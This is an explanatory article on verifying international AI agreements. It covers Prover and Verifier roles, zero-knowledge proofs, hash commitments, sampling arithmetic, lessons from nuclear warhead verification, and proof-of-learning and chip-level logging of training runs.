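# Verifier and Prover in AI verification: detecting cheating without exposing secrets

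## The Prover, the Verifier and what each must be sure of

AI verification means checking whether a state or company that builds or runs artificial intelligence follows rules it has accepted. Such rules might cap the computing power used to train a single model, forbid certain training data, or reserve a set of chips for civilian work. Developers train models and later run them (which engineers call inference) in data centres full of specialised chips, where very little of this activity is visible from outside. The owners want to keep it hidden because a rival could exploit a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its code, the customer data that pass through it, or the address of the building.

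*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines the Prover as the party that tries to show credibly that it complies with a rule, and the Verifier as the party that examines the evidence and judges. The Verifier can be another state or an international body, and the terms also apply to a company and its regulator. A country can hold both roles. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, each would have to prove its own compliance and check the other's, so a negotiator who demands an intrusive inspection as Verifier must be ready to host the same inspection as Prover.

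A Verifier can learn some things without permission, for example by photographing construction sites from satellites or recruiting intelligence sources. Arms control specialists call this unilateral verification, and it has sometimes been enough. Harack and colleagues note that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspection arrangements because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval buildup. American-Soviet nuclear agreements relied on unilateral methods until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles.

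Observers can learn much less from looking at a data centre. A satellite image shows its rough scale, but the same chips can train a forbidden model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. Even an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack and Trager work. Spies may learn more, but a state that confronts a rival with stolen evidence risks exposing how it got it. The more ambitious proposals therefore rely on cooperative verification, in which the Prover takes an active part. They still use satellites and spies to look for sites that the Prover has not declared.

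### What each party wants from a proof

Cryptographers already used the words "prover" and "verifier" for a problem of their own. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) described proofs that work as a conversation, in which the recipient has to ask questions and is convinced with overwhelming probability rather than certainty.

In a standard classroom example, a colour-blind Verifier holds two balls that look identical to him. The Prover claims that one is red and the other green. The Verifier hides the balls behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A Prover who sees a difference always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The Verifier never learns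 which ball is red, because he already knows whether he swapped them. The test works only if the Prover cannot predict the coin, since otherwise she could pass every round with two identical balls.

The game has the three properties that theorists ask for:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest Prover convinces the Verifier with very high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the Verifier accepts it only with very small probability, whatever the Prover tries.
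- **Zero knowledge:** the Verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

Ordinary proofs usually lack the last property. In the journal version of their paper, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) give the example of a network with a round trip that visits every point once. The natural way to prove that such a trip exists is to show it, which reveals far more than the fact that it exists.

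A Verifier cares most about soundness, and a Prover about zero knowledge. Both need completeness, because an agreement will also fail if honest Provers keep failing its checks.

In principle, the Verifier can be confident without the Prover giving up privacy. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains the statements whose proofs a computer can check quickly once someone has found them, and many questions about a recorded computation have that form. However, Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that such proofs for AI still required an enormous amount of computation.

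### What changes when the claim is about a building full of chips

A mathematical proof concerns a statement that both parties can write down, but a treaty concerns events, such as whether certain chips ran only certain programs last month. Those events must be recorded as data before anything can be proved about them, and a flawless proof about a false record establishes nothing about the chips. Similarly, a mirror behind the colour-blind Verifier would ruin the game with the balls without changing its mathematics, because the Prover could see whether the balls had been switched. In the physical world, soundness also depends on the device that gathers the evidence, who built it and who has had access to it since.

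A dishonest Prover can cheat in two ways. Spoofing means producing false evidence that passes the check, such as a log that leaves out a training run. Circumvention means doing the forbidden work somewhere the check does not cover, such as an undeclared building. A better sensor may stop spoofing without preventing circumvention.

Engineers can make a device tamper-resistant, so that it keeps working correctly when someone tries to alter it, or only tamper-evident, so that it shows when someone has altered it. Harack and colleagues consider both very difficult against a state with time and money. The parties also can't simply look inside a leading chip, because it has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and no known technique images them all without destroying the chip. No known technique proves that two chips are identical either, so a laboratory can't take one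 apart to find out for certain what is in another. Laboratories can image simple single-layer chips from older production lines, which are often good enough for monitoring equipment, though not for AI computation.

The Prover's privacy also depends on hardware. A device that computes only the agreed answer may still leak other data through a covert channel, a path by which information leaves a monitored system unnoticed. Power consumption is one such channel. According to Harack and colleagues, power readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal data from an AI chip, even one with strong built-in protections, while aggregated readings do not pose the same risk. Human inspectors can also leak information, because they remember what they see on the way to the machine.

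### Why the demands collide

Suppose the Verifier wants to attach a recording device to a cable in the Prover's data centre. It wants to build the device itself, because the Prover could rig one that the Prover built, and it wants to choose which records to examine without giving notice. The Prover is wary of putting a rival government's electronics on its most sensitive network, so it asks to open and study the device first, and to put its own filter on the line that carries the results out.

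These requests are reasonable, but they would also help a Prover cheat. A Prover that has studied the device can build a copy and practise deceiving it in private, and one that has handled the device may have altered it. A filter that removes stray signals can also remove an alarm. Advance notice of an inspection gives the Prover time to cover up unrelated secrets, but also time to stop a forbidden run. The Verifier may also abuse its demands by asking to see a site for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear inspectors addressed this problem decades ago with the information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

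If the parties take turns testing the device, each in its own closed laboratory, whoever handles it last could have modified it. Harack and colleagues conclude that no fixed order of tests removes this suspicion, and they propose a facility where engineers from both sides examine the hardware together. For devices that the parties can test quickly, they also mention a cheaper option, which is to choose the next tester at random and leave the number of rounds open. A party tempted to tamper then cannot rule out another test by the other party.

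The Verifier also has secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for a model's knowledge of biological weapons, which may have to contain such knowledge. A Prover that sees the questions in advance can also prepare a model that passes the test but defeats its purpose. Yet the Prover wants to know exactly what a test will do to its data, which is hard to establish if it must not see the test's content.

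### The transparency-security tradeoff

Political scientists had described the general form of this conflict before anyone applied it to AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the main impediment to arms control, because it must reveal enough about a state's arming to assure the other side without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. If the Verifier needs more transparency than the Prover can tolerate, there is no agreement, even if both would be better off with one. Vaynman's seminar at Harvard's Belfer Center, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, dealt with one such threat, monitoring information that also reveals a state's other capabilities or targets.

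The tradeoff varies a good deal in severity, partly because, according to Harack and colleagues, some checks reveal more sensitive information than others. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that they would expose the security apparatus that protected him, and that foreign powers would use this knowledge to attack his regime. A Prover that refuses to cooperate may therefore be hiding a violation or guarding a secret unrelated to the rule.

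Specificity matters as much, because a check that revealed only compliance might involve no tradeoff, however secret the object. The Biological Weapons Convention lacks a formal verification protocol partly because no such check is available. Defensive and offensive work look so alike that a Verifier would have to study the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets, to tell them apart. What the Verifier already knows also matters. If its spies have seen everything that an inspection would reveal by accident, the inspection does the Prover no further harm.

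In AI verification, the conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets may be sharpest over the location of chips. The Verifier wants to confirm that every chip is where the Prover declared it, but a military that depends on those chips will see this as a request for a list of targets.

Whether technology can loosen the tradeoff is disputed. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the mixture of civilian and military uses shapes the prospects for arms control. Harack and colleagues cite it among earlier work that judged AI verification politically infeasible, and they object that such work did not examine privacy-preserving computation. The objection is partly right, because cryptography can make a check far more specific than a human inspection, but cryptography helps less when the Prover fears the equipment itself. Better verification makes more deals possible,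 but a commentary from Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides have to be open to a deal in principle before anyone can settle how to share information safely.

### Proving that something does not exist

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. This matters because most of the important rules are prohibitions, such as bans on training runs above the limit, second data centres and hidden cables. A state can show the Verifier many compliant buildings without fully proving that it has no others that break the rules.

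Harack and colleagues write that practitioners cope by starting from declarations, because an inspector can test a list of named sites and machines, and by using intelligence to look for omissions. They also rely on some inputs being finite. If a country has 100,000 advanced chips and can account for the work of 95,000 of them, at most 5,000 remain for anything forbidden. This limit holds only if the total count is right, and secret chip production would make it wrong.

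### Commitments

Much of this accounting relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The usual way to make one is with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the result begins 185f8db3, and the rest differs too. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that give the same string, or to work backwards from a string to an unknown input.

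Suppose on Monday the Prover writes the log entry "job 17, inference, 512 chips", adds a long random number, hashes the two together and sends the hash to the Verifier. Without the random number, the Verifier could hash every plausible entry until one matched. In June the Verifier asks about job 17. The Prover reveals the entry and the random number, and the Verifier hashes them and compares the result with the hash from Monday. If the Prover has changed "inference" to "training", or 512 to 511, the hashes will not match.

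A Prover can commit to a million entries in this way and later open only the few that the Verifier picks. The Prover must commit before it knows which entries the Verifier will choose, or it could correct only those.

A commitment cannot guarantee that the data is true. A false log entry can be hashed just as an accurate one can, and its hash will still match when the Verifier checks it later. The Verifier therefore also needs to know how the entry was produced, which requires looking at the device that recorded it.

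### How many checks are enough

"There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," the US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about the INF Treaty in 1988. Verification can work without it if the Prover is a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the idea in cryptography in 2007, and Harack and colleagues apply it to states that try to demonstrate compliance while looking for ways around the checks. Such a party stays honest when

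chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Random sampling determines the chance of detection. If a share p of the records is false, one random check finds no false record with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all find none with probability (1 − p)^k. The Verifier therefore catches at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the Prover misreports 0.1% of its computations, 3,200 checks will catch it about 96% of the time. To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection.

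| Random checks | Chance of catching 0.1% misreporting | Penalty must exceed the gain by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.6 |
| 3,200 | 95.9% | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1.00 |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 3,200 checks give the same chance of detecting a given rate of cheating whether a large data centre ran ten million computations or ten billion. This makes sampling practical and limits how much the Prover must reveal. Checks also accumulate, so if the Prover keeps cheating at the same rate, a Verifier that makes only 100 checks a day has a 95% chance of catching it within a month.

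The formula assumes that the Prover cannot predict which records will be sampled and that checking a false record always exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false records they touch, the 96% drops to about 80%. The formula also assumes that the false record is in the pool. A computation in an undeclared building has no record to sample, so no number of these checks can detect it.

A mismatched hash does not prove that the Prover cheated, because a memory chip that flipped a bit can also cause one. A Prover that can pass off its violations as malfunctions is less likely to be caught than the table suggests. The parties therefore need to know the ordinary error rate of their equipment beforehand and agree on an investigation that can distinguish malfunctions from cheating.

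The penalty may be the weakest term. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank sceptical of arms control, contends that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It adds that Washington keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Even if one rejects NIPP's general view, enforcement is difficult when the main punishment for a violation is to end the treaty, because that also harms the victim. More sampling does not help, since even near-certain detection deters only if the penalty exceeds the gain (see the last row of the table), and a state that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret AI project might accept almost any penalty.

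### The ideal of verifiable confidential computing

Harack and colleagues call the arrangement that would satisfy both parties "verifiable confidential computing." Under it, nobody else can tell what the Prover computed, but the Prover can later prove, at a time and place of its choosing, exactly and completely what it did. Completeness is a demanding requirement. Ordinary verifiable computing shows that a machine performed a given computation, but not that it did nothing else, which the Prover must show to prove it obeyed a prohibition.

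No known system achieves the ideal. In one proposed approximation, both parties inspect the Prover's data centre and monitor everything that crosses its boundary, while hardware inside issues commitments to the data and code of each computation. The Prover later brings the records to an audit facility, a computing site that both parties have checked. Software there confirms that the records match the commitments, tests them against the rules and releases only the agreed result. The commitments could come from devices on the network cables or from confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip runs code that the machine's owner cannot read. The chip also issues an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what code it runs.

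The approach covers only rules that software can test on digital records. It is also harder to apply when an AI system uses outside tools such as the internet, because data then routinely cross the boundary in both directions, and Harack and colleagues say the resulting problems may have no solution. Security is also an open question. Harack thinks existing confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but its designers did not build it to withstand the great powers, and he would not bet on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

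## How nuclear inspectors measure a warhead without seeing its design

Since the late 1980s, arms control researchers have been trying to build a measuring device that two rival nuclear powers could both trust. Past treaties did not need one because they counted missiles, submarines and bombers as a proxy for warheads. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, covered only deployed strategic weapons and expired in February 2026. A warhead in storage or awaiting dismantlement has no missile attached, so an inspector has to confirm that a closed container holds a real weapon before counting it. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, note that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state.

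Radiation can show what is in the container. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a detector that sorts the rays by energy produces a spectrum that is hard to imitate. But the spectrum also depends on the mass, composition and shape of the material. A rival could use it to model the weapon, and a state without nuclear weapons could use it to design one. The owner of the warhead (the Prover, or "host" in the nuclear literature) therefore can't let the Verifier's inspectors see the measurement that would convince them.

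### Two tests for one device

An information barrier keeps the full spectrum inside a closed unit, where a computer analyses it and shows the inspectors a green or a red light. Both parties have to trust the unit, and *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes a separate process for each. In certification, the Prover makes sure that the unit does not release secrets. In authentication, the Verifier makes sure that the unit works as designed and that the light reflects a genuine measurement.

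A Prover could easily certify a unit if nobody else ever touched it, and a Verifier could easily authenticate one if it could take the unit away. But MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, expect both parties to insist on being the last to inspect the unit in private. The Verifier fears a hidden switch that turns the light green, and the Prover fears a hidden memory or transmitter. MacArthur and colleagues suggest that the Prover certify several copies and that the Verifier randomly choose which to use and which to take away for study.

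Testing the unit on site provides limited assurance. Engineers normally check a radiation detector with a source that its designer doesn't know about and that the device has no information about. Here the source would have to be several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, in the Prover's building, and MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how to place it in the unit without the Prover knowing which source it was. After the measurement, the Verifier might want to open the unit to confirm that nobody had rigged it, but by then the unit has processed classified data, so the Prover has good reason to keep it.

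The Prover wants complete confidence that nothing leaks, while the Verifier usually settles for "appropriate" confidence that the result is true. MacArthur and colleagues think reciprocity limits the effect of this imbalance, because today's Prover will be the Verifier on the next visit, and either party can veto the inspection system's design. That argument is weaker when only one party has anything to inspect.

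### What the device should look for

The parties also have to agree on what counts as a warhead. In an attribute check, they choose a few properties, and the unit displays a yes or no for each. This method does not require the Prover to supply a secret reference object. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in their Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002, checking whether an item contained plutonium, whether the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass, and whether its isotopic composition was within set limits.

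However, a Prover that knows the threshold also knows how much material it can remove without being caught. If the minimum were 500 grams, it could remove everything above that from a weapon and still pass. Raising the threshold would catch more diversions but reveal more about real weapons. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that attributes have to describe real warheads, so they may be sensitive themselves.

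A template check compares the object with a reference warhead, often called the golden copy. It can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that nobody has removed material, but only if the reference is genuine. The Verifier can gain confidence that it is genuine by choosing a deployed missile at random and watching the Prover remove a warhead. With an ordinary information barrier, the parties must then store the reference measurement securely between inspections, even though it contains the secrets the barrier is supposed to protect.

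### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began working on these problems together in 2007. Hoibraten (2011) described their initiative as the first collaboration on warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. They had legal as well as military reasons for secrecy, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping Norway acquire nuclear weapons and Norway from seeking such help.

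One project dealt with managed access, the procedures that let inspectors into a sensitive building while limiting what they can see. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, the partners completed two exercises based on a fictional agreement, in which a nuclear state announced that it would dismantle one class of warhead and invited a non-nuclear state to verify the process. The partners reported making progress without transferring any weapons information. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) records that their later research also examined confidence in the verification process itself, which suggests that sound procedures had not settled whether the process could be trusted.

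The other project produced two information barriers. The first confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, a stand-in for the material in a real weapon. The second was designed to measure the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which helps to distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel. It used a simple 8-bit microcontroller, and the partners published its circuit diagrams and software so anyone can examine the design. Inspectors can't tell from the published design alone whether the device in front of them matches it.

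In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) judged that after thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a viable inspection system with an information barrier. They considered a system viable if a Prover would allow it near classified items and a Verifier would believe its results with high confidence.

### A measurement that never records the secret

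In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method designed to avoid collecting the secret at all, which they developed in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014). A source sends neutrons through the object to detectors on the far side. Dense parts block more neutrons than light parts, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside, much like an X-ray. The Prover prevents this by loading the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture.

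This example uses a single detector and invented numbers. The parties agree that every detector should finish at 1,000 counts, the number an empty detector would record with no object in the way. Suppose a genuine warhead lets 700 counts through at this position. The Prover, working alone, preloads the detector with 300. After the exposure, the detector reads 1,000, and the Verifier has learned nothing because it knew that number in advance. If the Prover presents a hoax that lets only 500 counts through, the detector reads 800 and the Verifier rejects the object.

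A cheating Prover would preload the hoax's detector with 500, so that it also reads 1,000. The Prover must therefore also prepare a detector for the reference warhead, and the Verifier randomly decides which detector goes with which object.

| Preload | Behind the genuine reference (adds 700) | Behind the hoax (adds 500) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 500 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The Prover escapes detection if the random choice matches both preloads to their objects, but if it swaps them, the readings are 1,200 and 800, both wrong. If the Prover instead preloads 400 in each detector, the readings are 1,100 and 900 either way, and repeated tests would expose the difference. The choice does not affect an honest Prover, because its preloads are interchangeable. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the Verifier's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

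The random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything either. Neutrons arrive at random, so a count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the Prover loaded exactly 300 every time, only the other 700 would vary, by about 26, and a Verifier who saw enough repetitions could work out the 700 from the scatter. The Prover avoids this by using neutrons to make the preload, so that it also varies at random. The total then scatters like any other count that averages 1,000, whatever share of it comes from the preload.

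The secrecy depends on the Prover's honesty. If a hoax produces a reading of 800, the Verifier learns something about how it differs from the reference. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, regard this as a possible deterrent, because a Prover that cheats puts its own secrets at risk. But a Prover that makes an honest mistake with a preload could also leak information.

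### The test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues built a small version of the system. They used bubble detectors instead of electronic ones, which one party might rig and the other might use to spy. Bubble detectors contain superheated droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, so the experimenters could count the bubbles in photographs.

The experiment used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood in place of a warhead. The team measured the reference pattern, preloaded seven detectors with its negative, and fired 14-MeV neutrons through the objects from a single direction. They repeated each test ten times and added up the bubble counts, which were expected to total 1,191 per detector.

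When Philippe and colleagues tested the correct pattern, the counts scattered around 1,191, as theory predicted, and showed no sign of the cubes' arrangement. The system clearly detected three of the four false patterns they tried: a mirror image of the reference, a pattern with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so rejecting objects at this level would also mean rejecting that share of genuine warheads. For differences of this size, they recommend a tighter criterion or repeated testing.

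Philippe and colleagues also calculated the Prover's odds of escaping detection in a larger inspection, with one genuine reference and nine other objects. The Prover's best strategy is to make all nine objects fakes and to prepare nine preloads that match them. The one genuine preload is paired with the reference with probability 1/10. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and if the test misses mismatches 10% of the time, the Prover's chance of escape is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. They think this may be low enough to deter a Prover, and more rounds would lower it further.

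In this protocol the Prover makes the detectors and prepares the preloads in private. The Verifier takes some detectors home to check their calibration, assigns the rest at random and sees only the bubble counts. The Verifier still has to trust that the reference is genuine and that nobody has swapped an object or detector since the parties last checked it. The Prover has to trust that the inspectors can't measure anything about the detectors except the bubbles, because other traces left by the neutrons could reveal the preload. Philippe and colleagues address this by having the inspectors do everything in view of both parties.

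The experiment is good evidence that the comparison works in principle, but it used no nuclear material, and a pattern of cubes is far simpler than a weapon.

### Older and simpler electronics

Some AI researchers have drawn a pessimistic lesson from this history. A 2026 draft design for monitoring data centres quotes a review's statement that there is no accepted method for proving an electronic system free of vulnerabilities. Kowitt and colleagues, citing a 2015 review of warhead verification by Jie Yan and Alexander Glaser, claim more specifically that current inspection techniques cannot rule out undeclared circuits in a digital measuring system, which can contain millions of transistors with features of about 50 nanometres.

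Kütt and Glaser responded by building an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s with a well-understood processor. That processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed it and rebuilt it transistor by transistor. Kütt and Glaser argue that nobody designing the chip in the 1970s would have planted a weakness for use against an inspection system that did not yet exist, and that such a slow processor leaves little room for hidden software.

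The old computer compared gamma spectra in twelve broad energy bands and needed two to three minutes per measurement at a typical count rate. In 150 measurements of each object, it clearly distinguished a cobalt-60 source from the same source with a little caesium-137 added. An earlier barrier from American laboratories had used Windows XP to collect its data. Since the old computer worked well, much of the complexity in past designs was probably unnecessary.

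It is hard to prove that a 6502 processor is old, because manufacturers still make them. Kütt and Glaser propose examining individual chips with X-ray microscopes or finding evidence of when a factory made them. Their machine also needs newer circuit boards to connect the detector. Kowitt and colleagues object that the parties must still authenticate the software and stored data in such a machine.

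One device built for this purpose has no software. It consists of about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, most about a centimetre across. An inspector can X-ray them or cut them open, and only 15 ever carry the raw detector signal. A pulsed source fires neutrons at the object, and the slower ones reach the detector later, so arrival time indicates energy. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in one window and hardly at all in the other, so the ratio of the counts indicates how much uranium-235 is present. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a gap of six standard errors.

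The Verifier sees the counts, so the Prover puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam to mask the object's own contribution. Engel and Danagoulian, who developed this masking in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), say it falls short of zero knowledge because it aims to protect most useful information but not necessarily all of it.

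Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still slip in a malicious part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply or the cables. They also have not tested the circuit against hoaxes with the right material in the wrong shape. The parties would have to alter the circuit by hand to look for something new, whereas they could reprogram a digital system.

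### What carries over to computing

In the zero-knowledge protocol, the Prover fixes its preloads before the Verifier makes a random choice. This order carries over directly to AI verification, where the Prover might commit to a set of computing records before the Verifier picks which ones to open. The parties can also agree in advance on the test and the one result it will release. The dispute over the last private inspection also arises in AI verification, and the complexity of AI chips makes it harder to settle.

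Simple hardware helps only with simple tasks. An Apple IIe can compare twelve numbers with twelve others, but it can't rerun part of a large AI model to see whether the Prover described it correctly. For narrow tasks, such as ensuring that a link carries data in only one direction, designers might still use simple hardware that both parties can inspect.

The larger difference is that a warhead is in one place at a time, so inspectors can seal its container, test it again from another angle and follow it to the hall where workers take it apart. A model's weights are a file, which the Prover can copy and send to another building. If the Prover deletes a model in front of inspectors, they still don't know whether another copy exists. Nuclear inspectors have a related problem with warheads that the Prover never declared, but the Prover can't make another warhead by copying a file.

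Template checks are also much less useful for AI. It took years of physics research to find a way to compare two warheads without revealing their designs, while a Verifier can compare two files by their hashes in moments. That would help if a rule allowed only models on an approved list. But most proposed rules concern what a computer did over weeks or months, and so many different computations could comply that there is no single reference copy to compare against. An inspector also cannot return to a finished computation and measure it from another angle, so the Verifier depends on records that the Prover made while the computation was running.

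## Proving how a model was trained from records of the run

A finished model consists of billions of numbers, and an inspector who studies them can't reliably work out what data or how much computing power produced them. Rules about training therefore call for records made during the run. Training lends itself to record-keeping because it proceeds in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them (the loss) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it:

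new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment to the weights. If the Prover hands over the weights from before and after a training step, along with the batch and the settings, a Verifier with a suitable computer can repeat the step and compare the results.

### Proof-of-learning

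*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol based on this idea. It is meant for commercial disputes in which a company wants to prove that it trained a model that somebody else claims, or a client wants to know whether a contractor did the training. The Prover saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) every k steps. It also keeps a list of the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. It encrypts this record so that only the Verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it so that nobody else can claim it later.

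The Verifier first checks that the initial weights look random or come with a proof of their own. It then measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and reruns the segments with the largest moves in each pass through the data. Honest steps tend to be small, so a forger's errors should be easiest to spot there. The Verifier accepts a segment if

distance between rerun weights and declared weights ≤ δ,

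where δ is a tolerance that the parties set beforehand.

These checks need a tolerance because computers can get slightly different results even when nobody cheats. Chips round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. A large chip adds many numbers at once, in an order that can vary between machines.

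Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier, using a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Rerunning a single step produced an error of about 0.001, but rerunning all 78,000 steps produced an error of 0.96, even with the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order. Software settings that force more predictable arithmetic reduced this to 0.57, but they slowed training, made the model less accurate, and did not help with a larger classifier. The Verifier therefore has to restart from saved checkpoints. One checkpoint per pass through the data, which developers commonly save anyway, kept the error well below 1.

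The protocol is meant to stop a forger who has the finished weights but did not train them. Jia and colleagues distinguish four things the forger might try to produce:

- an exact copy of the original proof (retraining-based spoofing);
- a different but valid proof for the same model (stochastic spoofing);
- an invalid proof that passes the checks anyway (structurally correct spoofing);
- a valid proof for an altered copy of the model that performs equally well (distillation-based spoofing).

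They count a forgery as dishonest only if it costs less than training the model. That makes sense for theft, but a state that wants to disguise a forbidden run may be willing to pay for a second run. The state also has the true record of the first run to work from, which a thief does not.

### Shavit's proposal for catching hidden runs

Proof-of-learning also covers only the runs that the Prover chooses to declare. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) tried to remove that choice by having the chips keep their own records. (Chinchilla is a language model whose training run he uses as one of his yardsticks.) His proposal has four steps.

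1. At random moments, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so this copy contains only a fragment. The firmware hashes the fragment and stores the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The Prover keeps the fragment itself. If the timing were predictable, the Prover could load other weights just before each snapshot.
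2. The Prover keeps a training transcript for every run, containing the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints. At first it gives the Verifier only hashes of these files.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of who owns each one. They check the serial number, read the log and look for signs of tampering. A Prover that does not want inspectors in its data centre can send the chips to a neutral site.
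4. For every logged hash, the Prover must supply a transcript that explains it. An audit facility with no outside connection checks the files against their hashes, reruns selected segments and then tests the transcript against the rule.

The snapshot can identify a training run because a fragment contains millions or billions of values. Even if each value could only be 0 or 1, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible fragments, so an unrelated training run would not produce the same one by accident. A Prover that can't explain a hash fails the inspection, just as a company that can't account for a payment fails an audit.

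The number of chips inspectors must check depends partly on what share of the Prover's chips the illegal training uses. Suppose a rule caps training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations and the Prover owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Snapshots from before the run reaches the cap don't show a violation, since the Prover could still have stopped in time. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching a run that continues to twice the cap. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day, so the illegal half of the run takes about 115,000 chip-days. Spread over a year, that would occupy 314 chips, or 0.314% of the Prover's stock.

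Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that it has saved at least one in a 30-day monitoring period is 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore exposes the run with probability 0.00314 × 0.95 = 0.00298. For a 90% chance of detection, the inspectors need n samples such that

(1 − 0.00298)^n = 0.1,

which gives n ≈ 771 a year, or about 63 every 30 days.

| Size of run (operations) | Chips needed for a year | Samples a year, stock of 100,000 | Samples a year, stock of 10 million |
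| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

A training run of a given size uses a smaller share of the chips as the total stock grows, so inspectors must check more chips to find it. By contrast, when a fixed share of records is false, the number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records. A Prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more chances to find each one. Shavit estimated that monitoring ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of about 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Faster chips and more efficient training methods increase the number needed.

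These calculations assume that the firmware's logs are accurate and the register is complete. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but this usually causes physical damage, which Shavit relies on the inspectors to find. A harder problem is that the same chips also run climate models and other unrelated programs, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until someone solves this, some chips must be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of weight logging on chips as medium and gave a timescale of one to five years.

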